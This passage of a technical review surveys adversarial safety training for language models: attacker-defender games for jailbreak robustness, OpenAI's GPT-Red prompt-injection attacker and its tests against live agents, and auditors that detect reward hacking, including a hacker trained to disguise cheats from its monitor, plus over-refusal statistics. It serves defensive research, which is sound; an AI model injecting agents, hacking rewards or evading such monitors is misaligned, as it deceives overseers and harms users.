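| Game, with examples (recommended) | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
| Game, without private planning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B recovered less. Its chat score fell from 24.7% to 17.7% in the game, and the examples brought it back only to 21.4%. The examples also raised its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 14.0% to 21.4%.

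Training on fixed attacks hurt chat quality almost as much as training against a learning opponent, so the opponent is probably not the cause. The private planning is a more likely cause, because without it Qwen2.5-14B kept its chat score and still gave fewer harmful answers than the recommended version. But without the planning, Llama-3.1-8B helped with only 52.8% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the recommended version. A developer would therefore have to test the recipe again on each new family of models.

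### AdvGame's gains and Llama's over-refusal

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared the results with Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o to judge safety. For the Self-RedTeam models, they used the Qwen version that Liu and colleagues had published and trained a Llama version themselves with the public code. ArenaHard, in the last row, measures general helpfulness, and higher scores are better.

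| Measure (%) | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
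| Help with disguised harmless prompts | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Help with harmless questions that sound dangerous | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame is by far the better method for Qwen. It cut harmful answers by at least 70% on all four tests and raised the ArenaHard score, but it reduced help with disguised harmless prompts by about six points. Knowledge scores barely changed on either model.

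The Llama results are much less even. AdvGame nearly eliminated harmful answers on WildGuardTest but hardly improved on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. The model also refused about 30% of the disguised harmless prompts, nearly all of which it had helped with before. Paulus and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to a weaker attacker, which they think could not write the harder harmless prompts that would have taught the defender when to help. They left such prompts out of the training data to study the game by itself, but suggest adding a varied set.

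Other defences show that a method can lower its harmful-answer rate by refusing more. Paulus and colleagues tested LifelongSA, which also trains an attacker and a defender as separate models but freezes one while the other learns. Its defender, built on the slightly older Llama-3-8B, gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of the disguised WildJailbreak prompts, but it helped with only 11.2% of the harmless ones and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard. Liu and colleagues found that after latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, Llama-3.1-8B answered just 0.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

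The Self-RedTeam columns also serve as an outside check on Liu and colleagues' results. They reported that training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change. The two teams graded answers differently, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but the measured gain depends on which team's grading is used.

### What the learning opponent adds

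Training on any difficult prompts might produce much of this improvement. To find out what a learning opponent adds, Liu and colleagues trained some defenders on fixed attacks instead. Without the chat examples, the game beat fixed attacks on at least eight of the nine measures for each of the four models with ordinary safety training.

With the examples mixed in, the comparison is much closer. The game did better on eight of nine measures for the smallest Qwen model and seven for the largest, but on only three for Qwen2.5-7B and two for Llama-3.1-8B. For every model, it did better on the disguised requests from WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, and worse on DAN by less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues report that the game improved on fixed attacks by a further 17.3%, but that figure is for Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two models on which it did best.

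In one version of AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker to use the right format but not to win. It still wrote new prompts. The defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% in the full game and 69.6% before training. On HarmBench the rates were 5.1%, 4.7% and 31.6%. The defender can therefore get most of AdvGame's gain without an attacker that learns to win, although training the attacker to win roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak. Replacing the judge's side-by-side comparisons with separate scores had a larger effect on HarmBench, raising the rate to 14.1%.

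A learning opponent has a clearer effect on the attacks. Liu and colleagues report that self-play produced attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attacks had narrowed to a few themes. They measured diversity by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its content and checking how similar the lists were. The self-play attacker was only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model, so self-play seems mainly to have prevented a loss of variety that training would otherwise have caused.

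Liu and colleagues also argue that the trained attacker's attacks were new, because the untrained model predicted them much less well than its own. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.6 on its own attacks and 24.7 on the trained attacker's. The increase shows that the attacks changed during training, but it is weaker evidence of ingenuity, since clumsy writing also raises perplexity.

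### Why a fixed benchmark can overstate robustness

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that somebody wrote before the defender existed. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the defender answers prompt $x$ harmfully. If the benchmark stores one disguise $x_i$ for each of $N$ harmful requests $s_i$, its expected attack success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i).$$

An attacker that can search a set $\mathcal{A}(s_i)$ of disguises for each request will look for the one that works best. If the search always succeeds, the rate becomes

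$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x \in \mathcal{A}(s_i)} h(x).$$

If an attacker tries every disguise in a set that includes the one stored in the benchmark, its success rate can't be lower than the rate measured on the benchmark, and it may be far higher. Suppose every request has ten possible disguises and the defender resists nine of them, including the stored one. The success rate on the benchmark is then zero, but an attacker that tries all ten succeeds every time.

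The version of HarmBench that Liu and colleagues used has 1,500 stored attacks from 15 methods. Ten of those methods tailor an attack to a particular model, and they targeted older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. An attack that exploits a quirk of Vicuna may fail against Llama-3.1-8B simply because the newer model doesn't share the quirk.

The training can also resemble the test. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both take their seeds from WildJailbreak and report results on disguised prompts from the same project. The defenders didn't train on those prompts, but they practised on similar subjects, and AdvGame used samples of the disguised prompts for validation during training. A low rate on WildJailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate on attacks from elsewhere.

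Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt based on the target's responses, and GCG uses the target's gradients. The next table compares their success rates with those of HarmBench's stored attacks.

| Attack (% successful) | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
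| HarmBench, stored | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

Every adaptive attack did better than the stored ones. Against AdvGame's Qwen defender, TAP succeeded about twice as often and GCG more than five times as often. Different judges graded the stored and adaptive attacks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, AdvGame kept most of its advantage against PAIR and TAP, so its robustness does not come only from familiarity with old attacks.

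Self-RedTeam's advantage shrank more. Liu and colleagues had reported that training cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 39%. Paulus and colleagues measured a drop from 45.0% to 37.2%, a relative reduction of 17%. In Liu and colleagues' multi-turn test with X-Teaming, the success rate against the same model fell from 88% to 80%, but the test used only 50 harmful requests, so the difference was four requests.

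### Using a trained attacker to test other models

A trained attacker could be useful for testing models after the game ends, since adaptive attacks give a better estimate of robustness. Paulus and colleagues had their attacker write ten prompts for each HarmBench request and counted a success if any of them worked. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, more often than PAIR or TAP, and on 34.4% against the original Llama-3.1-8B, less often than either. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts as they go, but this attacker had no access to the target's replies.

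Paulus and colleagues describe AdvGame's trained attacker as a general-purpose tool that developers can use on arbitrary models. Their evidence for this is limited. They tested it on the original Qwen and Llama models, but the defenders it trained against started from those same models. The only other targets from outside AdvGame were the Self-RedTeam versions of the two models, where it succeeded 40.9% of the time against Qwen and 15.9% against Llama. The trained attackers from MAGIC and TriPlay-RL were tested on more diverse targets, and their success rates varied widely between models.

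### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, for use on its own products. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced the system in July, and the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains how it works. GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injections*, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey the people it works for. An indirect injection is hidden in material that an agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file. A direct injection appears in the conversation itself and is meant to override higher-priority instructions.

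A round proceeds as follows:

1. The software picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as making the agent leak simulated private data. It also fixes the place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and tests it on the defender. It can see how the defender responded, revise the attack and test it again.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, for a reward of 0, if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
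4. The defender meets the final attack while it works on its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.

The last condition, that the defender must also complete its task, serves the same purpose as the harmless seeds in Self-RedTeam. A defender could resist every injection by ignoring everything it read, but it would then fail at its task. The rewards are usually not zero-sum, because an agent can resist the attack and still do the task badly.

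Testing attacks before submission makes them considerably stronger. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack through a series of tests worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

GPT-Red also trains against many defenders at once. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When there are several defenders that resist different attacks, it has to probe each one for its weakness. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen models, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual models.

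The paper repeats the comparison between learning and frozen opponents in a smaller experiment with direct injections. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was also learning. Later versions of the attacker beat nearly all earlier versions of the defender more often than earlier attackers had, so the attacker doesn't seem to have forgotten old tactics as it learned new ones.

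GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent OpenAI production model. OpenAI says this is the largest documented safety training run.

### How GPT-Red compares with human testers

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. OpenAI rebuilt them internally and used GPT-5.1, an older model, as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

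Part of the gap exists because GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when Wallace and colleagues asked it for a single attack without access to the target. With access, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So the 84% reflects repeated automated testing as well as skill at writing attacks. The researchers also caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

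Two other tests used targets closer to real products. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item, to have a new item ordered and sold at a loss, and to cancel another customer's order. In the second test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did equally well on the easier ones, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

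### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then added a set of its attacks to GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was therefore not a player in GPT-Red's game, and the process that trained it resembles the older cycle of attack and repair, with a much stronger attacker. OpenAI has repeated this process over several releases, using earlier versions of GPT-Red.

OpenAI's main claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. This ratio doesn't show how often either model fails, since a drop from 60% to 10% and a drop from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. The other published results range from almost no failures to failures on nearly half of the attacks.

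| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | None, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1%, compared with 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | From 11% to almost 50% |

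The second and third rows show that a fixed benchmark can miss attacks that work, even within a single set of scenarios. GPT-5.6 resisted every stored attack, but GPT-Red could still find new ones that succeeded.

A rate of under 4% sounds low, but it is a rate per attempt. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

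$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.04$, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are harder than others and GPT-Red learns from its failures, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The 84% for GPT-5.1 counts scenarios instead of attempts, so comparing it with the 4% would exaggerate the improvement. But the test leaves out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

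The last row of the table shows the most demanding test. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say can prevent any model from scoring 100%. Even so, the figure of under 4% clearly does not apply to the strongest attacks.

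These comparisons also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its training on injections. Some of GPT-5.6's robustness may come from being a more capable model. OpenAI reports that the added training did not affect ordinary capabilities, and says it also checked for over-refusal.

Wallace and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.6 withstands attacks that unfold over several turns. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on these attacks, on attacks through images, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content.

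### What outsiders can check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that adversaries can't use the abilities it gained in training. Outsiders therefore can't rerun its attacks or reproduce the 84% and 0.05% figures. The copy of the competition is also internal. GPT-Red generated five of the six benchmarks that the paper uses to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on direct injections. The sixth, TensorTrust, is an outside benchmark of attacks from an online game.

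Researchers can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods to test OpenAI's broader claim that the model resists injections it was not trained on. The code for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame is public, so outsiders can examine those systems more closely by retraining the models, changing the judge or replacing the attacker. Paulus and colleagues, for example, trained a Llama version of Self-RedTeam for their own tests.

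## Training a detector against a model that cheats its reward

When the defender is a classifier, it wins by correctly labeling what the attacker writes. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a game of this kind to detect harmful text. Beigi and colleagues later used one to detect reward hacking, which is harder because there are no labels showing which of the attacker's answers are cheats.

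### DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues trained DuoGuard, a guardrail classifier that screens messages between users and an assistant and flags unsafe ones. They collected about two million labelled examples from public sources, but 81% were in English. To get more in French, German and Spanish, they trained a second model, the generator, to write them. The generator takes a labelled text and writes eight new versions in the target language. It has one instruction for safe texts and another for unsafe ones, so that each new version should keep its original's label.

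If $y$ is the correct label for the new text $\tilde x$, the generator's reward is

$$r = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A text that the classifier labels correctly with 90% confidence earns the generator 0.11. If the classifier gives the correct label only a 10% chance, the text earns 2.30. In practice, the generator trains by DPO on pairs in which a text that fooled the classifier beats one that didn't. The classifier then trains again from scratch on the original data plus the texts it got wrong.

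Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that with a suitable KL penalty, the alternating updates converge to it, shrinking the distance by at least a fixed fraction each round. Like AdvGame's uniqueness argument, this proof doesn't apply to neural networks.

DuoGuard has only half a billion parameters, but its average F1 score on six English tests was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a guardrail model from Meta with 8 billion. F1 accounts for both missed harmful texts and false alarms. DuoGuard was also faster, taking 16 milliseconds per input compared with 59 for LlamaGuard3. However, most of its English lead comes from a single test, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and LlamaGuard3 scored 48.5. On the other five tests, DuoGuard led by about 5 points on average, and LlamaGuard3 did better on two of them. The game seems to have helped most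 in Spanish and German, where the classifier improved greatly after the first round of new texts.

In DuoGuard's game, the seed text comes with the correct label, but when a reward model gives an answer a high score, no label shows whether the answer is excellent or a cheat.

### What the score leaves out

In the first stage of Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues freeze a trained reward model and train two other models, a hacker and an auditor. The hacker starts as a copy of the reference model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The auditor is a separate network with 25 to 50 million parameters. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it takes the activations $h_{x,y}$, a list of 4,096 numbers from the reward model's second-to-last layer, and estimates the probability $A_\xi(h_{x,y})$ that the answer is genuine.

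The auditor reads the activations because the score discards most of what they contain. In a typical reward model, the last layer multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$R_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h_{x,y}.$$

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reduces human preference to one direction, $w$, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two answers can have very different activations and still get the same score.

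Other directions in the same activations can be informative. Luo and colleagues took the differences between the activations of preferred and rejected answers, then found the directions along which those differences varied most. On comparisons about humour, a reward model with 2 billion parameters and an ordinary single score was right 69.0% of the time, while one of the other directions reached 96.4%. The second figure is inflated because it is the best result among 100 directions on a small test, but it suggests that the activations held information about humour that the score did not capture.

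Beigi and colleagues found a similar gap for cheating. Among answers that the reward model scored above 0.85, they counted 32 genuine answers and 74 cheats in the sycophancy task, 10 and 109 in the answer-length task, and 2 and 303 in the coding task. Genuine answers and cheats overlapped heavily in score, so a cap on high scores would have penalised both. They differed much more clearly in how closely the activations followed the direction from a rejected answer to a preferred one.

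Two other works find signs of reward hacking in activations without training an adversary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that hacked answers are outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the activations of the language model, rather than the reward model, at each token it writes. The monitor is trained on data from two versions of one language model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking.

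These detectors learn from cheats that were not adapted to evade them. Adversarial Reward Auditing gives its hacker a higher reward when the auditor mistakes the hacker's answers for genuine ones, so the auditor also learns from cheats adapted to evade it.

An earlier game made the reward model the defender. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), a language model and a reward model take turns training. The language model learns to raise its score, while the reward model learns to score a set of approved reference answers further above the language model's answers. The reward model also keeps training on ordinary human comparisons, but in the pairs added for the game, the language model's answer is always labeled worse than the reference, even when it is just as good.

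Continuing to update the reward model can repair its faults, but each update could also change what its activations mean, and an auditor that reads them would have to learn them again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys methods that train the evaluator and the model together, and describes another risk: the two may settle on exploits that both accept. Freezing the reward model gives the auditor stable activations to read, though the auditor still has to adapt to the hacker.

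### Choosing examples of cheating

The auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and cheats to train on. Beigi and colleagues use the preferred answers from the reward model's training data as the genuine examples, after checking them against a ground-truth measure for each task. The cheats have to come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's answers score highly because they are good. If the auditor trained on all the high-scoring answers as cheats, it would learn to flag good answers too.

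The researchers therefore compare each of the hacker's answers, $y_h$, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. They start with two differences in activations:

$$u_x = \frac{h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}}{\lVert h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rVert}, \qquad \Delta h = h_{x,y_h} - h_{x,y_l}.$$

The vector $u_x$ is the direction of improvement from the rejected answer to the preferred one, scaled to length 1. The vector $\Delta h$ runs from the rejected answer to the hacker's. From these they compute

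$$C = \frac{u_x^\top \Delta h}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert + \epsilon}, \qquad G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{R_\theta(x,y_h) - R_\theta(x,y_w)}{\lvert R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\rvert + \epsilon}\right), \qquad S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

$C$ measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. $G$ measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $S$ is high only when the hacker's answer scores unusually well and in an unusual way.

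Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.7, the rejected one 0.4 and the hacker's 0.95. Then $G = 0.25/0.3 \approx 0.83$. If $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 0.67 and the hacker's answer is probably a cheat. If $C = 0.9$, $S$ is only 0.08 and the answer seems to be a better version of what people already preferred.

Two answers can get the same score from a reward model but have different values of $C$. Suppose a toy reward model has just two activations, one that rises with accuracy and one that rises with length, and its score is their sum. The preferred answer beats the rejected one by 0.3 in accuracy and has the same length. One answer from the hacker adds 0.09 in accuracy and 0.46 in length, while another adds 0.37 in accuracy and 0.18 in length. Both score 0.95, but $C$ is about 0.2 for the padded answer and 0.9 for the accurate one.

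The rule has two weaknesses. A cheat that scores no higher than the preferred answer has $G = 0$, so the auditor won't train on it as a cheat. $G$ can also become large when the preferred and rejected answers have nearly equal scores. If the rejected answer in the example had scored 0.68 instead of 0.4, $G$ would be 12.5. Even an answer with $C = 0.9$ would then get an $S$ of 1.25, almost twice the value for the likely cheat.

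A single pair of answers also reflects only part of what makes an answer good. If the preferred answer won because it was more accurate, an answer that is better because it is clearer might have a low $C$. Conversely, if people preferred an answer because it flattered them, $u_x$ points towards flattery, so a flattering cheat has a high $C$ and is not selected. Checking the preferred answers against a measure of task performance should remove some of these pairs, but only where such a measure exists.

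### The auditor's two losses

The auditor trains to reduce the sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda_C\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Con}}.$$

The first is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier with two labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}\big[\log A_\xi(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{cheat}}\big[\log\big(1 - A_\xi(h)\big)\big].$$

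A cheat adds 0.24 to the loss if the auditor gives it a 21% chance of being genuine, and 2.30 if the auditor gives it a 90% chance. The auditor therefore learns most from cheats it confidently accepts and genuine answers it confidently rejects.

The other is a contrastive loss. It acts on the auditor's own internal representation of each answer $i$, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Con}} = -\sum_{i} \frac{1}{\lvert P(i)\rvert} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{k_{ij}}{\sum_{a \neq i} k_{ia}}, \qquad k_{ij} = e^{\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j/\tau_c}.$$

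The first sum runs over a batch of answers, and $P(i)$ contains the other answers in the batch with the same label as $i$. The weight $k_{ij}$ grows with the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$. The loss falls as representations become more similar within each label and less similar between labels. The constant $\tau_c$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. At the default of 0.1, an answer with a similarity of 0.9 counts 7.4 times as much as one with 0.7, compared with 1.5 times as much if $\tau_c$ were 0.5.

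Beigi and colleagues tested each loss alone and both together, comparing the auditors by AUC, the probability that an auditor gives a random genuine answer a higher estimate than a random cheat (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the sycophancy, length and coding tasks, the AUC was 0.76 with cross-entropy alone, 0.73 with the contrastive loss alone, and 0.82 with both. Raising the contrastive loss's weight from the default 0.1 to 0.5 removed the benefit of combining them, with an AUC of only 0.75.

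They argue that the contrastive loss works poorly on its own because it leaves the auditor poorly calibrated, meaning that the auditor doesn't learn to output accurate probabilities. Poor calibration could explain why such an auditor is a worse filter, but not why its AUC is lower, because AUC depends only on how the auditor ranks answers.

The auditor size needed also varied by task. Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters reached an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.76. Performance stopped improving at about 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code. The researchers suggest this is because length is a surface feature, while manipulated tests in code leave subtler signs.

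### What the hacker earns

The hacker trains with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}_H = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y) + \lambda_A \log a\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H_\psi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad a = A_{\xi^*}(h_{x,y}),$$

where $H_\psi$ is the hacker and $A_{\xi^*}$ is a slowly changing copy of the auditor. The first term rewards a high score from the reward model. The logarithm is zero when the auditor is certain that an answer is genuine and becomes more negative as its suspicion grows. The KL penalty, with $\beta_H = 0.1$, discourages the hacker from winning with strange text that no ordinary assistant would write.

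With the evasion weight $\lambda_A$ set to 0.5, an estimate of 0.21 lowers the hacker's reward by 0.78, and an estimate of 0.89 lowers it by 0.06. Before the KL penalty, a cheat that scores 0.95 with an estimate of 0.21 therefore gets a reward of 0.17, while an answer that scores 0.75 with an estimate of 0.89 gets 0.69. The hacker gains more by disguising its cheats than by raising their scores slightly.

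With an evasion weight of 0.1, the average AUC fell to 0.75, presumably because evading detection earned the hacker little reward and the auditor trained on easy cases. A weight of 1.0 kept the AUC at 0.82, but models later trained with that auditor became less helpful and solved fewer coding problems.

The objective doesn't require the hacker to cheat, since an excellent honest answer can also earn a high score and a high estimate. Beigi and colleagues therefore tested how often different objectives led to confirmed cheating, a measure they call exploit yield. The logarithmic objective had an exploit yield of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the gated reward, $R_\theta A_\xi^\gamma$, which they use after the game to train the final model. A third objective, which subtracted a penalty proportional to $1 - A_\xi$, reached 0.63.

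The researchers attribute the gap to the gated reward pulling the hacker towards ordinary good answers, because these also earn a high score and a high estimate. The logarithmic objective has the same effect, so the gap more likely comes from how each objective treats a cheat that the auditor already suspects.

Suppose a cheat scores 0.95 and the hacker finds a disguise that raises the auditor's estimate from 0.05 to 0.10. The hacker gains 0.35 under the logarithmic objective with a weight of 0.5, and 0.025 under the proportional penalty with the same weight. Under the gated reward with $\gamma = 2$, it gains less than 0.01, so it has almost no incentive to keep improving the disguise. Exploit yields followed the same order as these gains.

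Using a weaker hacker made the final result only moderately worse. A model later trained with the auditor hacked at a rate of 36.4% when the hacker had used the logarithmic objective and 39.8% when the hacker had used the gated reward.

### Keeping the hacker and auditor in step

The auditor learns from labelled examples, which is much faster than the trial and error of reinforcement learning. If it gets too far ahead of the hacker, it gives nearly all the hacker's answers an estimate close to zero, and the hacker can't learn which changes would make a cheat more convincing. If it falls behind, it misses new kinds of cheating. Beigi and colleagues control this balance in several ways.

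The game begins with a 200-step warm-up in which the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates. An auditor that has barely trained gives unreliable estimates, so the warm-up lets both sides develop a basic strategy before the researchers use the auditor's estimates to control the pace.

After the warm-up, the auditor is updated only when the hacker appears to be winning, meaning that the auditor's average estimate for the hacker's recent answers is above 0.5. Otherwise the auditor stays frozen while the hacker catches up. The average can also be high because the hacker is writing honest answers, in which case the selection rule based on $S$ has to keep those answers out of the auditor's examples of cheating.

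The auditor could also forget old cheats as it learns new ones. Suppose the hacker first pads its answers and then switches to flattery. An auditor trained only on recent answers would see less and less padding, and the hacker could return to it. To prevent this, the software stores up to 1,000 difficult answers and mixes them into later training. It stores an answer only if its $S$ is high and the auditor still classifies it as genuine. When the store is full, the software removes answers that the auditor now detects easily.

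Beigi and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to its opponent's average past strategy. The comparison is loose because the store keeps only the hacker's past examples that the auditor finds difficult. Once the auditor learns to detect a cheat, the example can leave the store, and the auditor may later forget how to detect it.

The remaining device is the slowly changing copy of the auditor that sets the hacker's reward. Each auditor update moves the copy only 0.5% of the way towards the current auditor, so half of a sudden change takes about 138 updates to reach the copy. Without this delay, the hacker might adapt to a temporary quirk of the auditor, the auditor might correct it, and the two could repeat this cycle without improving. AdvGame averages its models' parameters for a similar reason, but uses the averaged copies to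 write the training data.

The next table shows how the average AUC changed from its default of 0.82 when the researchers altered one setting at a time.

| Setting | Default | Lower value | AUC | Higher value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up steps | 200 | 0 | 0.77 | 400 | 0.82 |
| Hacker updates per auditor update | 5 | 3 | 0.78 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Average estimate needed for an auditor update | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
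| Answers in the replay store | 1,000 | 250 | 0.77 | 2,000 | 0.82 |
| Weight on the old copy of the auditor | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

No single change lowered the AUC below 0.77, so the game doesn't depend on one precise setting. But Beigi and colleagues completely removed only one device in the table, the warm-up. They changed the size of the replay store and the speed of the copy but never removed either, so the results don't show whether the game would become unstable without them.

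### Can the auditor recognise a cheat?

The main detection test used 500 genuine answers and 500 cheats, all with scores above 0.85. Beigi and colleagues compared the reward model's score, the auditor's estimate and a verdict from GPT-4, which read only the text of each answer.

| Detector | Average for genuine answers | Average for cheats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
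| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward model was bound to do badly, because the researchers chose answers with similar scores. The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a small detector trained for the task can beat a large model that wasn't. The auditor had trained on thousands of decisions about this kind of cheating, while GPT-4 had only an instruction. The researchers conclude that the reward model's activations carry a signal that inspecting the text doesn't fully capture. But the reward model computes its activations from the same prompt and answer, so any evidence of cheating in them must also be in the text. To show that reading activations is better than reading text, the researchers would need to compare the auditor with a text classifier trained on the same examples.

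Averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. An average estimate of 0.21 for cheats could come from an auditor that scores every cheat near 0.21, or from one that rejects 79% of them outright and fully accepts the other 21%. A model trained against the second auditor would have plenty of cheats to exploit.

Beigi and colleagues report error rates for the finished auditor on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. For sycophancy, it misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. The rates for length and code were slightly lower. These figures can't come from the same test as the AUC. An auditor that puts 93.2% of one group and 91.4% of the other on the correct side of a threshold must rank a random genuine answer above a random cheat at least 85% of the time (0.932 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85), but the reported AUC for sycophancy is only 0.82. The answers used for the error rates must therefore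 have been easier to classify, and the AUC is the more cautious estimate of the auditor's ability.

### Testing for a shortcut

Since $S$ uses the preference direction $u_x$ to choose examples of cheating, the auditor might learn to reject any answer that departs from that direction. It would then reproduce the selection rule's mistakes instead of recognising cheats. To test this, Beigi and colleagues trained auditors on examples chosen in different ways. They also built a second test that reversed the usual pattern, with genuine answers that departed from the preference direction and confirmed cheats that followed it. The table gives the average AUC over the three tasks.

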